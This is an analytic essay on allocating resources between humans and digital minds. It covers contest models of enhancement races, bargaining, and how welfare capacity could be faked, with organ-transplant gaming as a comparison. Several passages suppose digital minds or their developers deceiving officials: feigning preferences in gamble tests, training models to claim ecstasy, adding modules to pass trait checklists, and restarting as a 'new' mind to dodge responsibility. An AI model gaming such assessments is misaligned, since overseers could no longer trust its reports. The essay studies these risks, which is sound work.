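A fixed share can be no fairer than the circumstances in which it was set. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin himself rejected "starting-gate" theories, which give everyone equal resources once and then don't correct the inequalities that follow. If equality matters on the day the survivors in his shipwreck example land, it is hard to see why it should stop mattering a year later.

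But dividing everything again each year would bring back the problem that fixed shares were supposed to solve. Suppose two people start with $100,000 each and one spends $60,000 on a treatment. If they then divide the remaining $140,000 equally, each gets $70,000, and the other person has paid for half of the treatment. Dworkin avoids both extremes by making what people can have now depend on what they have had and used at other times. On his view, the enhanced person keeps the remaining $40,000 and has no complaint. This seems the best version of the view, since it can adjust shares for bad luck without adjusting them for capacity.

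Nozick objects that free choices upset any pattern of distribution. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a million people each willingly pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Humans might likewise sell their share of the world's resources to digital minds in return for enhancement treatments. If the law allows this, humanity's share could disappear within a generation, but if the law forbids it, people may not be able to pay for enhancement from their own share. A compromise would be to let people spend the income from their share but not sell the share itself.

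Newcomers may object that reserving a share of resources for humans is plain discrimination. The percentage alone is not enough to judge this objection, because the amount each individual gets also depends on population sizes. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds. If humans keep 10% of resources, each has about 111 times as much as a digital mind. If they keep 0.01%, each has only about a tenth as much.

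Shulman and Bostrom compare a protected human share to the sometimes expensive support that societies give to elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison works best when the share is small. They are more doubtful about defending the share by appealing to community ties, because an AI adviser or assistant may be closer to someone than a human stranger on another continent is.

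Designers could also create digital minds that approve of the human share. Shulman and Bostrom find this less objectionable than engineering a child's wishes, because a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences and may be able to avoid causing it inner conflict. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent does not reliably protect AIs, particularly when somebody has engineered it. Designing digital minds to approve of an unfair arrangement would not make it fair.

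Reserving a slice of resources for humans also gives people a reason to argue about who is human. An upload with a human past may function exactly like a newly designed digital mind. The two have the same moral status under the non-discrimination principles that Shulman and Bostrom recommend, but only the upload could claim part of the human slice. A human who wanted to enhance might then stop just short of any change that would disqualify them.

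Officials could avoid defining "human" by giving a share to everyone alive on a certain date and letting them keep it whatever they become. Copies would split the original's share, and children would inherit from their parents. But a digital mind switched on the next day would start with nothing, as would a child whose parents had spent everything on becoming happier.

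## Whether allocation by capacity would start a wasteful race

After Ines enhanced herself and Ruth followed, each had $50,000 a year, as before, minus what the treatments had cost. The same could happen across a whole society that gave larger shares to people with greater capacity for welfare. Everyone would pay to raise their capacity, and nobody would gain on anyone else. Fixing shares in advance would prevent this but has drawbacks of its own, so it matters how wasteful a race would be.

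### A contest for shares

The standard economic model of this trap is the contest Gordon Tullock described in 1980, in which rivals spend money to win a prize and each one's chance of winning equals their fraction of the total spending. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the model to lobbying, lawsuits and wars, and notes that the fraction can also be the share of the prize each rival receives. Dividing resources in proportion to capacity has the same form, with capacity in place of spending. The例 example below is an illustration built for this question rather than a forecast, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

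Suppose n claimants divide a budget R in proportion to their capacities. Everyone starts with no capacity and can buy it at a cost of c per unit. Everyone also values a unit of resources at one, so costs and winnings are in the same currency. A claimant who buys a units, when the others have A units between them, ends up with

R·a/(a + A) − c·a

One more unit of capacity brings in R·A/(a + A)² and costs c, so the claimant keeps buying until

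R·A/(a + A)² = c

All the claimants face the same choice, and Corchón proves that in the only equilibrium they all choose the same amount. A is then (n − 1)·a, and a + A is n·a, which turns the condition into

R·(n − 1)/(n²·a) = c, or a = R·(n − 1)/(c·n²)

Each claimant receives 1/n of the budget, the same as if nobody had bought anything. But each has spent c·a, and together they have spent R·(n − 1)/n, which is half the budget with two claimants and 90% with ten. If ten people share $1 million, each receives $100,000 but spends $90,000. They would all be better off if nobody bought anything, but anyone who was alone in not buying would receive nothing.

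Total spending on capacity doesn't depend on its price. If treatments became half as expensive, everyone would buy twice as much, so cheaper enhancement would not end the waste. A tax could reduce it. If the government doubled the price with a tax equal to c, claimants would buy half as much capacity and spend the same total, but half of that money would be revenue that the government could give back.

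*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the same figure of (n − 1)/n for Tullock's contest and notes that it shrinks when costs rise steeply. If the cost of capacity grows with its square, the loss is half as large: a quarter of the budget for two claimants and 45% for ten. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reviews laboratory studies in which people often spent more than the equilibrium amount, so real losses may be larger than the model predicts.

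The waste also depends on how strongly shares respond to capacity. In the general formula for diminishing returns, a welfare maximiser gives each being a share proportional to its efficiency raised to the power (1 − r)/r. In the contest above, r = 1/2 and the power is 1. At r = 2/3 the power is 1/2, and claimants waste half as much. In Neenan's figures for humans, r is 1 or above, and greater efficiency then brings no extra share. A race to become more efficient might therefore never start among people like us. It is easier to imagine a race to get rid of satiety, which would lower r.

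### Capacity that is worth having anyway

The best reply to the charge of waste is that a greater capacity for welfare is valuable for more than the larger share of resources it brings. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) make a similar argument about memory and intelligence in *Cognitive Enhancement*. They accept that if cognitive enhancements were purely positional goods, so that one person's gain was always another's loss, people would waste time and money on an "arms race". But a good memory or a creative mind is usually valuable to its owner even if everyone else has one too. The same seems at least as true of the ability to enjoy life.

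To include this in the model, let each unit of capacity be worth b to its owner, apart from any resources it wins. The claimant now ends up with R·a/(a + A) − (c − b)·a, which is the earlier expression with c − b in place of c. As long as b is smaller than c, the equilibrium becomes

a = R·(n − 1)/((c − b)·n²)

People buy more capacity than before, but their combined net loss, n·(c − b)·a, is still R·(n − 1)/n. Suppose two claimants share $1 million and each unit of capacity costs $1,000. If capacity has no value of its own, each claimant buys 250 units and loses $250,000. If each unit is also worth $500 to its owner, each claimant spends $500,000 on 500 units and gets $250,000 of value from them, so each still loses $250,000.

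This happens because the enjoyment offsets part of the cost of capacity, so rivals buy more of it. Capacity's own value therefore answers the charge of waste only if it covers the whole cost. If b is at least as large as c, people would enhance themselves even if their shares were fixed, so the allocation rule does not cause their spending. In this simple model they would then enhance without limit, but in practice rising costs or the limits of technology would stop them.

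However, the model is unfair to enhancement in one important respect, because it counts a dollar as worth the same to everyone, while the reason for giving enhanced people more is that a dollar does more for them. Suppose Ines and Ruth again share $100,000 in proportion to a, and each has welfare of a·ln x, where x is her income in thousands of dollars. With a = 1 and $50,000 each, both have a welfare of 3.91. A treatment would double a.

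If both women get the treatment, each still has $50,000, but her welfare rises by 3.91 to 7.82, before subtracting the welfare she loses to discomfort and lost time. If only Ines gets it, Ruth's income drops to $33,333 and her welfare to 3.51, so getting the treatment too would raise Ruth's welfare by 4.32, before the same subtraction. If the discomfort and lost time take away less than 3.91, both women get the treatment and both are better off. If they take away between 3.91 and 4.32, both get it and end up worse off than if neither had, but by no more than 0.41, about a tenth of the welfare each started with.

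The gap of 0.41 is the same however rich or poor the two are, but if they shared only $4,000, each would start with a welfare of 0.69 and could lose more than half of it. A race to acquire real capacity would therefore be most dangerous near subsistence, where many digital minds might live if nothing restrained copying.

### Rivals with unequal costs

So far all the rivals have paid the same price, but upgrading a human brain may cost far more than upgrading software. Suppose one human competes with one digital mind, at costs of c_h and c_d per unit, and write h and d for the capacities they buy. Each keeps buying until the next unit only just pays for itself:

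R·d/(h + d)² = c_h and R·h/(h + d)² = c_d

Dividing one equation by the other gives d/h = c_h/c_d, so the human's share is

h/(h + d) = c_d/(c_h + c_d)

If capacity costs the human a hundred times as much as it costs the digital mind, the human gets 1/101 of the budget, or about 1%. The two spend equal amounts, which together come to only about 2% of the budget, because the human has little hope of catching up and the digital mind has little need to pull further ahead. Little is wasted overall, but the human loses nearly all of its share to the race. Out of $1 million, the human receives $9,901 and spends $9,803 to get it, which leaves $98.

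The human's position gets worse with more rivals. Corchón shows that claimants whose costs are too high drop out. Against two digital minds with equal costs, a human stays in only if the human's costs are less than twice theirs. Against ten, the human's costs must be less than about 11% higher. Ten digital minds competing with each other use up 90% of the budget whether or not any human takes part. Waste was low in the two-sided case because the match was lopsided, so that result is no reason to expect low waste in a society with many similar digital minds.

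Corchón also considers rivals who can decide whether to enter. When n contenders compete for a budget R, each keeps R/n² after paying for capacity. If they could earn a fixed amount by doing something useful instead, contenders keep entering until R/n² falls to that amount. With a budget of $1 million and outside earnings of $10,000, there will be ten contenders. If digital minds could earn only $100 elsewhere, there would be a hundred, and together they would spend the equivalent of 99% of the budget on capacity.

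The model also leaves out the capacity humans already have, which would keep them a small share even if they bought no more. Claimants in the model choose once, at the same time, and know each other's costs, whereas real ones would watch each other and respond. The budget never grows, although some enhancements would make people more productive. Every dollar also counts the same, even though a human left with $98 would starve.

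Claimants could also spend on reducing their rivals' capacity. Corchón mentions that contenders in some contests invest in sabotage. When two claimants divide a budget in proportion to capacity, halving a rival's capacity increases your share as much as doubling your own. If blocking someone else's treatment is cheaper than having one, a maximising society could end up with less capacity for welfare than it started with.

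### Enhancements that go out of date

Continuing progress in enhancement could make the race harder to leave. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, supposes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best looks clunky within five years. People could replace a drug or an exoskeleton, but not a genetic change made when they were embryos. Some brain implants might work only if implanted in early childhood, and an operation on an adult might leave scar tissue that rules out another operation. In what Sparrow calls an "enhanced rat race", people would enjoy a few years ahead of everyone else and then spend the rest of their lives falling behind.

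If resources were allocated by capacity, people who fell behind others in capacity would also lose income. For example, if the treatment for newborns gave each year's babies 10% more capacity than the previous year's, and nobody could upgrade later, a forty-year-old would have about 1/45 of a newborn's capacity. If shares were proportional to capacity, the forty-year-old would also get about 1/45 of a newborn's share, despite being no worse off in any other way than before.

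Sparrow argues that enhancement can lead to such a race even if people want it for its own sake. Someone who seeks a better memory only for the pleasure of remembering will still have to compete with younger people whose memories are better. He describes this as a collective action problem in which enhancing is the rational choice for each person, yet everyone might rationally prefer a world where nobody had the choice. He suggests considering a ban on enhancements that people can't update.

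He also expects people with outdated enhancements to suffer from regret and envy. This seems less likely if they enhanced their capacity for happiness. Someone who is delighted with life may not care that younger people are even happier, although they might care about the lost income.

According to *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Sparrow's argument depends on the speculation that gene editing will advance rapidly. Sparrow himself says that people might accept enhancements going out of date if they lasted three or four decades first. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that rapid obsolescence is a problem for supporters of enhancement, but denies that it is a decisive objection. Digital minds may be easy to update, but obsolescence may be more brutal for them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately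 run the newest edition on the same hardware, and they think economic pressure might make this common.

A ban would add little if shares were fixed, although some pressure to enhance would remain. Bostrom and Sandberg mention the suggestion that customers may prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff take alertness-enhancing drugs, so people who refuse the drugs could lose job opportunities. They compare this to literacy, which societies impose through compulsory schooling and severe disadvantages for anyone who can't read. Few people object, presumably because learning to read is well worth the effort.

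Rivals could also agree not to race. In the example with ten claimants, each would be $90,000 better off if all of them kept the agreement, but each would be tempted to break it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that treaty bots could make people take account of the harm they do to others, and this kind of agreement would be a natural use for them.

Sharing winnings within a group would also weaken the incentive. Suppose eight billion humans divide a common share equally. If one person's enhancement wins humanity another $8 billion, that person receives $1. Free-riding is usually a problem for groups, but here it would stop humans from enhancing themselves for money. Digital minds might not free-ride. Bostrom and Shulman expect that it will be possible to copy an AI to create a population with identical goals, whose members might invest for the group regardless of their personal return.

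### Choosing preferences in order to bargain

Losing satiety can win a larger share in bargaining, just as it did with normalised preferences. One standard solution, due to John Nash, picks the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Suppose a human and a digital mind both get nothing without a deal, and the welfare of each follows a square-root curve. They split the budget equally. If the digital mind then changes itself so that its welfare becomes a straight line, the human's share x is whatever maximises

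√x·(1 − x)

This is one third. If the human also gets rid of satiety, the two return to equal shares. As in the contest, both have changed themselves and neither has gained on the other. But this race has a natural end if neither can go further than making welfare rise in a straight line with resources, and it might take little effort for minds that can edit their own preferences.

Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) analyses a game in which two bargainers choose which utility functions to report to a fixed bargaining rule. For a class of rules that includes Nash's, the possible outcomes include divisions they could have reached by trading at market prices from equal incomes, given their true preferences. This is close to Dworkin's auction with equal tokens, so manipulation by both sides can still produce a fairly egalitarian result.

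The problem is much worse if only one side can misstate or change its preferences. The forum post *Lying in negotiations* shows that a bargainer who knows an honest opponent's preferences can get almost any outcome they like. They pick an outcome that the bargaining rule would produce if they had different preferences, then claim to have those preferences. A digital mind able to rewrite its own preferences wouldn't have to lie, because it could adopt the ones it needed. But it might then no longer value what it had set out to win.

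Preferences can also work as commitments. Someone who would rather have nothing than accept less than 60% of a sum may get 60% if others know this. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) traces this idea to Thomas Schelling and Robert Frank, and reports Tore Ellingsen's finding that evolution can preserve a taste for aggressive bargaining. Much depends on whether others can observe the preferences. But if a human and a digital mind sharing $1 million both become unable to accept less than $600,000, neither gets anything, a greater loss than in any of the contests above. Bostrom and Shulman worry about something similar among factions whose members can modify their own minds, where pressure to prove loyalty could lead to "spirals of exaggerated commitment".

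Being able to walk away from greedy partners offers some protection. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) models agents who choose whom to deal with, and finds that evolution can favour preferences that sustain efficient cooperation while guarding against exploitation, rather than pure selfishness or pure concern for efficiency. When agents have incomplete information, though, only preferences that combine efficiency with favouritism towards one's own group keep their advantage. That could be bad for humans if digital minds preferred to deal with each other. And nobody can choose their partners when everyone has to share the same public budget.

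### Telling a harmful race from a good one

A race can even be good if enhancement benefits people other than its owner. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that smarter or more creative people may solve problems for everyone. Let each unit of capacity be worth g to others, in addition to the b it is worth to its owner. Rivals ignore g when they decide how much to buy, so their choices stay the same, but the net loss becomes

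R·((n − 1)/n)·(c − b − g)/(c − b)

The race does more good than harm when g is larger than c − b. In the example where each unit cost $1,000 and was worth $500 to its owner, two claimants bought 1,000 units between them. If each unit also brings $600 of benefit to others, the units cost $1 million in total and produce $1.1 million of benefits. With fixed shares, the claimants would have bought none, because no unit was worth its price to its owner. Benefits to others on this scale are plausible for intelligence but less so for the capacity to feel pleasure, which mostly benefits the person who has it.

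A race might also reveal useful information. Frankel and Kartik consider workers who spend resources to prove their ability to employers, who then invest more in the better workers. This spending is worthwhile overall if the workers differ enough. In one simple case, the standard deviation of their ability must be larger than the average. Humans and digital minds could differ by much more than that, so learning which of them gain most from resources could be very valuable. But this favours a race only if there is no less wasteful way to find out.

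The best evidence would be how many people choose a treatment when it can't affect their share. If nearly everyone does, the treatment is worth its cost, and rewarding capacity would do little harm by encouraging it. If hardly anyone does, but people rush to get it once capacity increases their share, the race is probably harmful unless the treatment greatly benefits others. The harm would be greatest if many rivals had similar costs and their shares depended strongly on capacity. The total harm would be small if a single digital mind were far ahead of a single human, though the human would still be left with little.

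A government could test this by keeping shares fixed for some years and counting how many people had the treatment anyway. The count would be too low if many people wanted the treatment but could not afford it. Offering loans during the trial would help distinguish them from people who don't think the treatment is worth the price.

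## Whether a rule could tell real capacity from feigned and chosen from unchosen

A government that gives people more because they benefit more, or less because they chose to benefit more, has to find out how much each person benefits. In the examples so far, Tom's gain of 30 units from the grant and the digital mind's efficiency of 1,000 were assumptions. Officials would have to estimate such numbers from evidence that the claimants, or the companies that built them, have good reason to distort.

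### What choices and reports can show

Economists usually infer utility from choices. But choices don't determine the zero point or the unit of a utility scale, and without a fixed unit they can't show how strongly one mind wants something compared with another mind.

Suppose someone's welfare is a·ln x, and they can have either a sure income of S or a fifty-fifty gamble between $10,000 and $40,000. They will be indifferent when

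a·ln S = ½·a·ln 10,000 + ½·a·ln 40,000

The a cancels, and S is $20,000. Someone who gains ten times as much from every doubling of income would make the same choice. Efficiency, e, cancels too, because ln(e·x) adds ln e to both sides. An official who watched people choose between gambles would learn nothing about a or e, the two numbers that enhancement was supposed to raise.

The official could learn something about r, which measures how fast returns diminish. If a person maximises expected welfare, the gamble is worth a sure $25,000 to them if their welfare rises linearly with money, $22,500 if r is 1/2, and $16,000 if r is 2. But a digital mind with logarithmic welfare could pretend its welfare was linear by turning down a sure $24,000 for the gamble. With real money at stake, it would lose the equivalent of $4,000, since the gamble is worth only $20,000 to it, but that loss is small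 if a few such tests settle its income for decades.

Asking people how they feel has different problems. Tom might rate his life at 9 out of 10 before the treatment and 10 afterwards, even if his capacity for joy has tripled, because the scale stops at 10. Digital minds' reports are even less reliable. Language models learn from human writing, so a model may describe joy fluently whether or not it feels any, and its developers can train it to claim ecstasy or to deny having feelings. A company would prefer the claim of ecstasy if its product qualified for a stipend, and the denial if the company had to pay for the product's welfare.

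Behaviour might be harder to fake. A commenter on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* grades pain by its effects. Disabling pain constantly holds the sufferer's attention, and excruciating pain drives them to reckless or seemingly irrational acts. These grades could apply to very different minds, but a simple mind that cannot weigh one interest against another might act as if every pain were excruciating. A designer could also build a mind that abandons whatever it is doing in response to a very minor injury.

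The same commenter considers two brains that differ only in how sensitive their pain-causing neurons are. The more sensitive brain seems likely to feel more pain, but there may be no fact about how much more. That ranking would be enough to decide who should get a single painkiller, but dividing a budget in proportion to capacity requires a ratio.

### A method designed for animals

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made the most ambitious attempt to compare capacity for welfare across kinds of minds. It estimated "welfare ranges" for eleven farmed species, including pigs, shrimp and bees. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states a being can be in at one time. Multiplying it by lifespan gives the being's total capacity for welfare.

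The researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or compare its options. They then listed more than a hundred traits that might vary with those functions. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop responding to something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else. They searched the literature for evidence that each species had each trait, and combined the results in several models. Finally, they adjusted the estimates for the probability that the species feels anything and for how fast it might experience time.

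The median estimates, with a human at 1, were 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp. The estimates are very uncertain. For shrimp, the 5th percentile was zero and the 95th was 1.149. Nobody has proposed dividing a budget between a human and a shrimp in proportion to these numbers, but if someone did, the shrimp would get 3% at the median, nothing at the 5th percentile and 53% at the 95th. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders and acknowledges that they can't be independently checked.

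The method assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, and that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that the second assumption probably changes the comparison between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. That assumption could matter much more for digital minds. A mind with strong desires but no feelings would have a welfare range of zero under it, but might have a large one if welfare is getting what one wants.

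The designers of a digital mind could read the list of traits first and build the mind to score well, whereas pigs did not develop their traits to do well in a literature review. Suppose officials used a crude version of the method and scored each mind by the fraction of 100 traits it had. If a digital mind with 40 traits and a human with all 100 split $1 million in proportion to their scores, the digital mind gets about $286,000. If its owner then adds 40 simple modules, each just good enough to pass the test for one missing trait, its share rises to about $444,000, although it may not feel any more than before.

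Rethink Priorities scored each trait as present or absent because the literature rarely supports anything finer, but scoring digital minds this way would make cheating easy. Lowering an estimate when evidence is missing is a sensible precaution with animals, but here it would reward owners who paid for studies of their own products. The adjustment for the speed of experience uses the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady, and an owner could raise that rate by installing a faster camera.

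The crude test would also miss real enhancement. Tom had nearly all the traits on the list before his treatment, so tripling his capacity for joy would not change his score. A finer test might detect the change, but only if researchers knew which measurable trait varies with the intensity of pleasure.

*Reasons to be skeptical of Rethink Priorities*, a forum post, objects that the results depend on how much one thinks cognitive abilities matter to welfare. This is especially worrying for AI, which is already very good at many cognitive tasks, whether or not it feels anything.

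### What researchers can count in digital minds

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, mostly avoids the question of welfare. Measuring welfare would require predicting how future systems will work internally, and theories of welfare could disagree even about a system whose workings we fully understood. Shiller therefore uses "digital mind" more loosely than Shulman and Bostrom do, to mean an AI system with enough of five observable traits: stable goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and develop, and general intelligence. By this definition, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s.

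Some of Shiller's analyses also use a "degree of mindedness". Each trait scores 1, 2 or 3, and if the five scores add up to n, then

mindedness = n²/225

A system that scores 2 on each of the five traits has n = 10 and a mindedness of 44%. If its developer gives it a more distinctive personality, increasing that score to 3, its mindedness rises to 54%. Shiller says most welfare experts don't regard an idiosyncratic personality as necessary for welfare, and notes that the five traits don't solve the problem of gaming. This is no objection to using the formula for forecasting, but if stipends were proportional to mindedness, the developer would get about a fifth more money for changing the system's personality.

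It isn't even clear how many minds there are to pay. In Shiller's example, one model on one cluster of chips holds conversations as a hundred virtual friends. Shiller counts from the user's point of view and gets a hundred. If each friend received a stipend, the owner could increase the total paid by opening more chat windows.

### Livers and intensive care

Doctors and officials have decades of experience allocating scarce goods according to people's condition. For example, more patients need organ transplants than there are organs, and a patient's place in the queue depends on what doctors report or do.

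Before March 2002, American patients waiting for a liver in intensive care had priority over all other local patients, however ill the others were. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) recounts allegations that some University of Illinois patients supposedly in intensive care were spending weekends at home, and that one was in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university, one of several Chicago centres competing for livers, eventually paid a $2 million fine.

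The new system ranked patients by a score based on three blood tests, whether or not they were in intensive care. Snyder compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients in intensive care at the time of transplant fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, although the average recipient was slightly sicker than before by the new score.

The fall was largest where centres had rivals:

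| Local area | In intensive care, year before | In intensive care, year after |
|---|---|---|
| One transplant centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Several transplant centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |

Patients transplanted from intensive care also became sicker in the competitive areas, by about 5 points on the score compared with 1 point elsewhere. This suggests that competing centres had been admitting people to intensive care who didn't need it. Snyder doesn't claim that competition caused the behaviour, since areas with several centres may differ in other ways.

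Surprisingly, Snyder found no evidence that the cheating had sent livers to the wrong people. If it had, average sickness among all recipients should have risen most in the competitive areas after the reform, and it didn't. The likely explanation is that each centre moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the moves cancelled out. Everyone paid for intensive care beds that changed hardly anyone's place in the queue, which is much the same trap Ines and Ruth fell into.

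### Hearts and balloon pumps

The American rules for allocating donor hearts tie priority to treatment. In October 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets these rules, replaced three levels of urgency with six. Patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart, could qualify for the second-highest level, status 2. Carmack and Messick (2023) report in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* that people had warned OPTN during public consultation that doctors might use balloon pumps to move patients up the list, because the pumps are easier to insert than many other devices.

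Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation*, compared 1,567 patients listed in the five months from December 2018 with 1,606 listed in the same months a year earlier. They worked out which status the earlier patients would have had under the new rules. The share of later patients in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than the share of earlier patients who would have been in it. Use of balloon pumps rose by 4 points and requests for exceptions by 12, while use of low-dose heart drugs fell by 18.

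The change lasted. In 2017, 8.8% of heart transplants went to patients supported only by a balloon pump or only by ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. In 2019, 33.1% did, according to Colvin, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*.

One comparison makes it less likely that device use rose entirely because patients were sicker or doctors had come to prefer the devices for medical reasons. Physician's Weekly reports that Varshney and colleagues studied patients admitted with acute heart failure and cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. At American transplant centres, the adjusted odds of receiving a temporary device roughly doubled after the new rules. In other cardiac intensive care units, the proportion stayed at about 24%. These groups were small, with only 53 and 83 admissions in the other units, so the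 size of the difference is uncertain.

OPTN responded by requiring evidence that drugs had failed before a balloon pump could qualify a patient for status 2, except in emergencies. Carmack and Messick checked 2,206 earlier balloon-pump listings, and between 65% and 83% would not have met the new test. Doctors had not necessarily cheated in all those cases, because under the old rule they had no reason to try drugs first or to record that they had.

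The committee expected doctors to switch devices, so it also applied the test to pumps that doctors can thread through a blood vessel. Colvin and colleagues report that one such pump, the Impella, had indeed overtaken the balloon pump by 2024, with 974 recipients supported by it alone, compared with 716 for the balloon pump. The tighter test took effect only in September 2025. The committee did not extend it to the more invasive devices, reasoning that nobody would perform major surgery just to improve a patient's place on a list.

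The 2018 rules may still be better than the ones they replaced, even if they are open to manipulation. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* examined urgent patients who were not on ECMO and found that, after the change, fewer died or deteriorated while waiting and three-year survival was similar.

Better definitions can reduce manipulation too. An earlier study of heart listings, *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage gaming* (2004), found that centres with more competition listed more patients in the most urgent category. After OPTN clarified the criteria in 1999, the link was no longer statistically significant.

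### Six months without a drink

Liver doctors have also had to decide what to do about patients whose own choices contributed to their illness. Many transplant programmes have required people with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for six months before joining the waiting list. There are medical reasons for this, since some livers recover once the drinking stops, and six sober months may be a sign that the patient won't damage a new liver. But the rule also appeals to people who think that those who caused their own illness should have a weaker claim.

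Patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis who don't respond to drugs often die within six months, so making them wait six months for a transplant is often the same as refusing them one. In *Early Liver Transplantation for Severe Alcoholic Hepatitis* (2011), Philippe Mathurin and colleagues describe 26 such patients who received transplants without the wait. About 77% were alive six months later, compared with 23% of similar patients who did not receive a transplant. Three transplant recipients later started drinking again. The doctors chose patients with supportive families and a firm commitment to abstinence, so other patients might not do as well. Even so, requiring these patients to wait would have led to many deaths and prevented few relapses.

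The rule is a very poor test of responsibility, because it treats someone who grew up among heavy drinkers and started at fourteen exactly like someone who started at forty with full knowledge of the risks. Its advantage is that doctors can check it by testing for recent drinking, whereas nobody can test how free a person was when they began.

Officials who wanted to discount chosen capacity would also be tempted to rely on whatever they can check, probably clinic records. These would show that Miriam had a treatment that raised her capacity tenfold, and might show that it also cured her depression, but probably not whether she knew about another cure without that side effect. Her brother's records might look the same as those of someone who had the treatment purely for the money.

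A waiting period would at least make enhancing for the money less attractive. In the earlier million-dollar example, the extra income from raising *a* to 10 is worth about $178,000 at 5% interest if it starts now, but only about $109,000 if it starts in ten years. The delay removes almost two fifths of the reward without anyone having to judge a motive, but it would impose the same loss on Miriam.

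Digital minds could evade a discount more easily. Suppose a mind wants to upgrade itself but would get no credit for a capacity it chose. It could ask its designer to shut it down and switch on a "new" mind with the same memories and the greater capacity. If officials treat the new mind as a different individual, they would count its capacity as unchosen. They could hold the new mind responsible for the old one's choices, but only if they could tell where its memories came from.

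### How far the comparison holds

In both organ systems, the rules mostly changed the behaviour of transplant centres, which acted as the patients' agents. The centres ran the intensive care units and chose the devices, and they wanted to save their patients and compete with other centres. Digital minds would have agents too, and a developer who can rewrite the whole mind has more control than a hospital that can admit a patient to a particular ward.

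Organ allocation rules mostly prioritise patients by urgency, meaning how soon they will die without a transplant, whereas welfare maximisation prioritises people by how much they would gain. Patients also don't want to be ill. A balloon pump inserted only to move a patient up the queue is wasteful and risky, and the patient would rather not need it. But people would be glad to have a greater capacity for joy, so a rule that rewarded it would encourage far more real change than organ rules do.

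The most important difference is that doctors can check an urgency score against what later happens to patients. If patients with high scores die no sooner than patients with low ones, the score is wrong. OPTN discovered its problem with balloon pumps this way. Carmack and Messick report that patients who qualified for status 2 with a pump were dying at rates closer to those of status 3. No later event would expose an error in a welfare range, so an owner could inflate a digital mind's score for years without being detected in this way.

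Making tests expensive to fake, as with the invasive devices, would help only up to a point. If passing earns a permanent share of the economy, owners will pay a great deal to pass, and honest claimants will have to pay too.

### The rules that need the least measurement

Rules for dividing resources differ greatly in how much officials would have to know:

| Rule | What officials must find out | How claimants could mislead them |
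|---|---|---|
| Equal or fixed shares | Who counts as one claimant | Pose as several claimants |
| Guaranteed minimum | What each claimant needs to live | Become more expensive to run |
| Welfare maximisation | What each would gain from more resources | Usually by exaggerating the gain |
| Equality of welfare | How well off each claimant is | Understate their welfare |
| Priority view | Both welfare and gains | Understate the first and exaggerate the second |
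| Discount for chosen capacity | Capacity before and after, who chose it, and what they foresaw | Hide the choice, or have someone else make it |

Maximising welfare doesn't always require officials to measure efficiency accurately. Suppose they apply the general formula for diminishing returns and overestimate a digital mind's efficiency by a factor of ten. If r is 1/2, the ratio of its share to a human's is ten times too large. If r is 1, the mistake makes no difference. If r is 2, the ratio is about a third of what it should be, so the digital mind would get more by looking less efficient than it is. Officials who knew that r was close to 1 for everybody could stop measuring efficiency, but they couldn't just assume that r is close to 1 for digital minds.

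A guaranteed minimum requires information that is much easier to get, such as food prices and electricity bills. An owner could run a mind on wasteful hardware to claim more, but officials could limit payment to the cost of adequate hardware. The promise of a fantastically good life that Bostrom and Shulman propose would be much harder to administer, because officials would have to know when a life had become fantastically good.

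Giving claimants equal tokens in an auction, or a fixed share to everyone on a list, requires no estimate of welfare, so claimants gain nothing by lying about theirs. Officials would still have to decide whether the hundred virtual friends on one cluster are one claimant or a hundred, but under any of the other rules they would also have to decide that before they could measure anyone's capacity.
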